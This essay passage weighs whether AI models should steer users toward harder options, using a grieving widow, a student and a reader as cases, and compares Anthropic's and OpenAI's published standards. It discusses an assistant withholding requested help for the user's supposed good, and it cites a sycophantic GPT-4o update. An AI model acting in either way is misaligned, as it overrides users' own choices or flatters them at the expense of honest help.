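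In the widow's case, participants might first want the assistant to ease her pain, then decide it is wiser for it to notice how much she can bear tonight. That value could favour either reply, depending on what she wrote. For the student, they might want the assistant to notice whether she wants to be able to do it alone, instead of getting her unstuck. For the reader, they might want it to look for signs that she wants to be surprised. An assistant trained this way would respond to differences between users that a count of votes for each reply would hide.

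Edelman and colleagues want to keep values separate from tastes, fads and addictions, and one approach they describe counts something as a value only if it is part of living well. The widow's wish for the pain to stop might not qualify, nor might a reader's taste for cosy mysteries. Both are still good reasons to give people what they ask for, and a system that looked only for values could overlook them. Edelman and colleagues also say this kind of work is mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

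### Standards that companies write

Leading developers already write down how they want their models to behave. Edelman and colleagues object that ordinary prose doesn't reliably settle hard cases. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't determine how an assistant should respond when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both.

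*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for Claude, is more specific. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. It accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. By this standard, Claude should give the student the solution unless she has said she wants to learn the method or Claude has good reason to think she does.

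Askell and colleagues also warn against training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that the model would learn to care more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs. They also don't want it to avoid everything painful. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell says telling people something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, as long as it isn't harsh.

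OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

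Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance, and says that more than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

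| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Consider long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests | Attend to the circumstances of the people affected |
| Flattery | Avoid sycophancy, and don't value helpfulness for its own sake | Push back politely instead of agreeing with everything (February 2025 version) |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Strengthen people's ability to act for themselves, and test for emotional reliance |
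| Who sets the limits | Anthropic, then the business that deploys Claude, then the user | OpenAI, then the developer of the application, then the user |

Developers can use such a document directly in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training examples and rank responses. Rankings based on a written standard can take the place of raters' choices in RLHF, without depending on what pleased anyone at the time.

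But models don't always meet the standards. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. OpenAI said its models did not yet fully reflect the spec's October 2026 version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### Offering, nudging and withholding

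An assistant can promote a harder option in ways that leave people with very different amounts of choice. It can offer the harder option alongside the easy one, nudge people toward it by making it the simplest to select while leaving the alternative available, or withhold the easy option altogether.

| | Offer | Nudge | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | Suggest ways to get through tonight, and say that she can also talk about her husband | Ask about her husband first, and suggest ways to ease the pain if she asks again | Refuse to help her take her mind off him |
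| Student | Ask whether she wants a hint or the solution | Give a hint, and the solution on request | Give only hints |
| Reader | Describe an easy story and a hard one, and ask which she wants | Write the hard one unless she asks for something lighter | Refuse to write easy stories |

An assistant can offer someone a harder option without being paternalistic, although doing so every time can be tiresome. Withholding an easier option for the person's own good is usually paternalistic, but it may not be if they agreed to it beforehand. For example, if a student tells the assistant on Monday to give her only hints, whatever she says later, and then begs for the answer on Thursday night, the assistant is following her own rule if it refuses.

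The mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would let her overrule the coach on Thursday, so Monday's decision would have little effect. If the assistant never let her change her mind, it would ignore anything she had learned since Monday, for example that the assignment was much longer than she expected. As a compromise, the assistant could give her the solution after a ten-minute wait that she agreed to in advance.

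A business can also withhold something for reasons unrelated to the user's good. Askell and colleagues let companies that build products on Claude restrict what it discusses. They think Claude should generally follow the instruction "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested." An insurer could therefore stop its chatbot from talking candidly with the widow while she files a claim. That may be sensible, and she can talk to someone else, but the insurer chose it for its own convenience.

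### The case against deciding for people

The case against paternalism is strongest for the widow. If she asks for help to stop hurting and the assistant refuses because grief is valuable, it leaves her in pain for a benefit that may never come. A friend who withheld comfort so that she could grow would be cruel, even if the friend's ideas about grief were sound. The widow didn't choose this suffering, and the evidence that people must suffer to recover from a loss is weak.

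The assistant also doesn't know how her community mourns. During shiva, the seven-day Jewish mourning period, visitors often share memories of the person who died. In many Aboriginal Australian communities, people avoid saying a dead person's name, sometimes for years. A candid reply that used her husband's name and asked what he was like might comfort one widow and offend another. A designer who treats talking about the dead as the healthy way to grieve could be wrongly assuming that a local custom is universal.

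Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer certain replies. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward further conversation, even when a user would be better off with less of it. This could favour hard options as well as easy ones, because a candid talk about a marriage may take forty messages, while a tip for getting to sleep takes one. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who argues that such incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

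A friend who misjudges the widow hurts one person and can see her reaction, but a company that makes the same mistake in a default setting could hurt thousands of mourners before anyone notices. Most of them would never learn that the company had chosen how its assistant would respond to their grief.

### The steering in a default

Critics of training on approval can reply that it steers people too. A student who always gets full solutions may never discover that she likes working problems out. An assistant asked for a story has to write some kind of story, and a company's repeated choices will affect what many people read. Training can also make nearly every reply match what a modest majority prefers, so a widow who would have wanted candour may never see it. This limits her options even though nobody chose it for her good.

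This reply shows that companies can't avoid influencing people, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. It is a good argument for offering more options and telling people what the default is, and a much weaker one for withholding an easy option, because a company can always provide it on request.

The argument for a nudge depends on how easily people can undo it. Suppose a share p of students would do better with a hint. Each of them loses b if the assistant gives the full solution at once, because nobody can unread it. Each of the others loses only c, the bother of asking again. Starting with a hint is better overall when

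p × b > (1 − p) × c

If b is five times c, this is true when more than about 17% of students would benefit from the hint. But many of those students might ask for the solution anyway, as most students with unrestricted GPT-4 did in the high-school trial. If half did, they would lose the benefit and be bothered too, and the threshold would rise to 33%.

The widow, by contrast, can still have a candid conversation tomorrow if she gets comfort tonight, but she can't unhear a question that makes her cry just before work. The better default for her is probably a soothing reply that mentions the option of a candid conversation. For the reader, either mistake wastes an evening, so the assistant might as well ask what she is in the mood for.

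### What is good for people, and who may act on it

People who disagree about these designs may disagree about well-being, authority, or both. The size of b in the calculation above depends on a theory of well-being. A hedonist would count the pleasure the student eventually gets from solving problems, a desire theorist would ask what she wants, and most objective-list theorists would count her understanding even if she never enjoyed it. They would disagree in the same way about which outcome a well-being mode should predict.

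Whether an assistant may refuse to give her the solution is a separate question from what is good for her. An objective-list theorist can believe that the hint is better for her but that the decision is still hers. A hedonist can favour refusal if it would make her happier later. Nina Panickssery, a safety researcher at Anthropic, treats the two questions as one. Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that she doesn't think objective values exist, and that she wants companies to help people do "whatever they'd want" rather than impose such values on them. But people who believe in objective values can also oppose imposing them, and rejecting objective values isn't by itself a reason to let users decide.

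People who agree that a company shouldn't decide alone still disagree about who should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an assistant to negotiate its standards, and a moral graph is one way to collect their views. The widow would then depend on the judgement of people who mostly haven't lost a spouse and may not share her customs. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. That would give outsiders a public standard to hold the company to, but it wouldn't settle most of the choices at issue. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to enjoy the arts but no standard for how difficult a story should be.

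Autonomy makes the two questions harder to separate because some philosophers count it among the things that are good for people. Suppose working from hints is worth 5 to the student and making her own decision is worth 3. If autonomy is only one good among others, refusing to give her the solution does her more good than harm. If she has a right to decide, the assistant should give her the solution when she asks, even if those numbers are correct.
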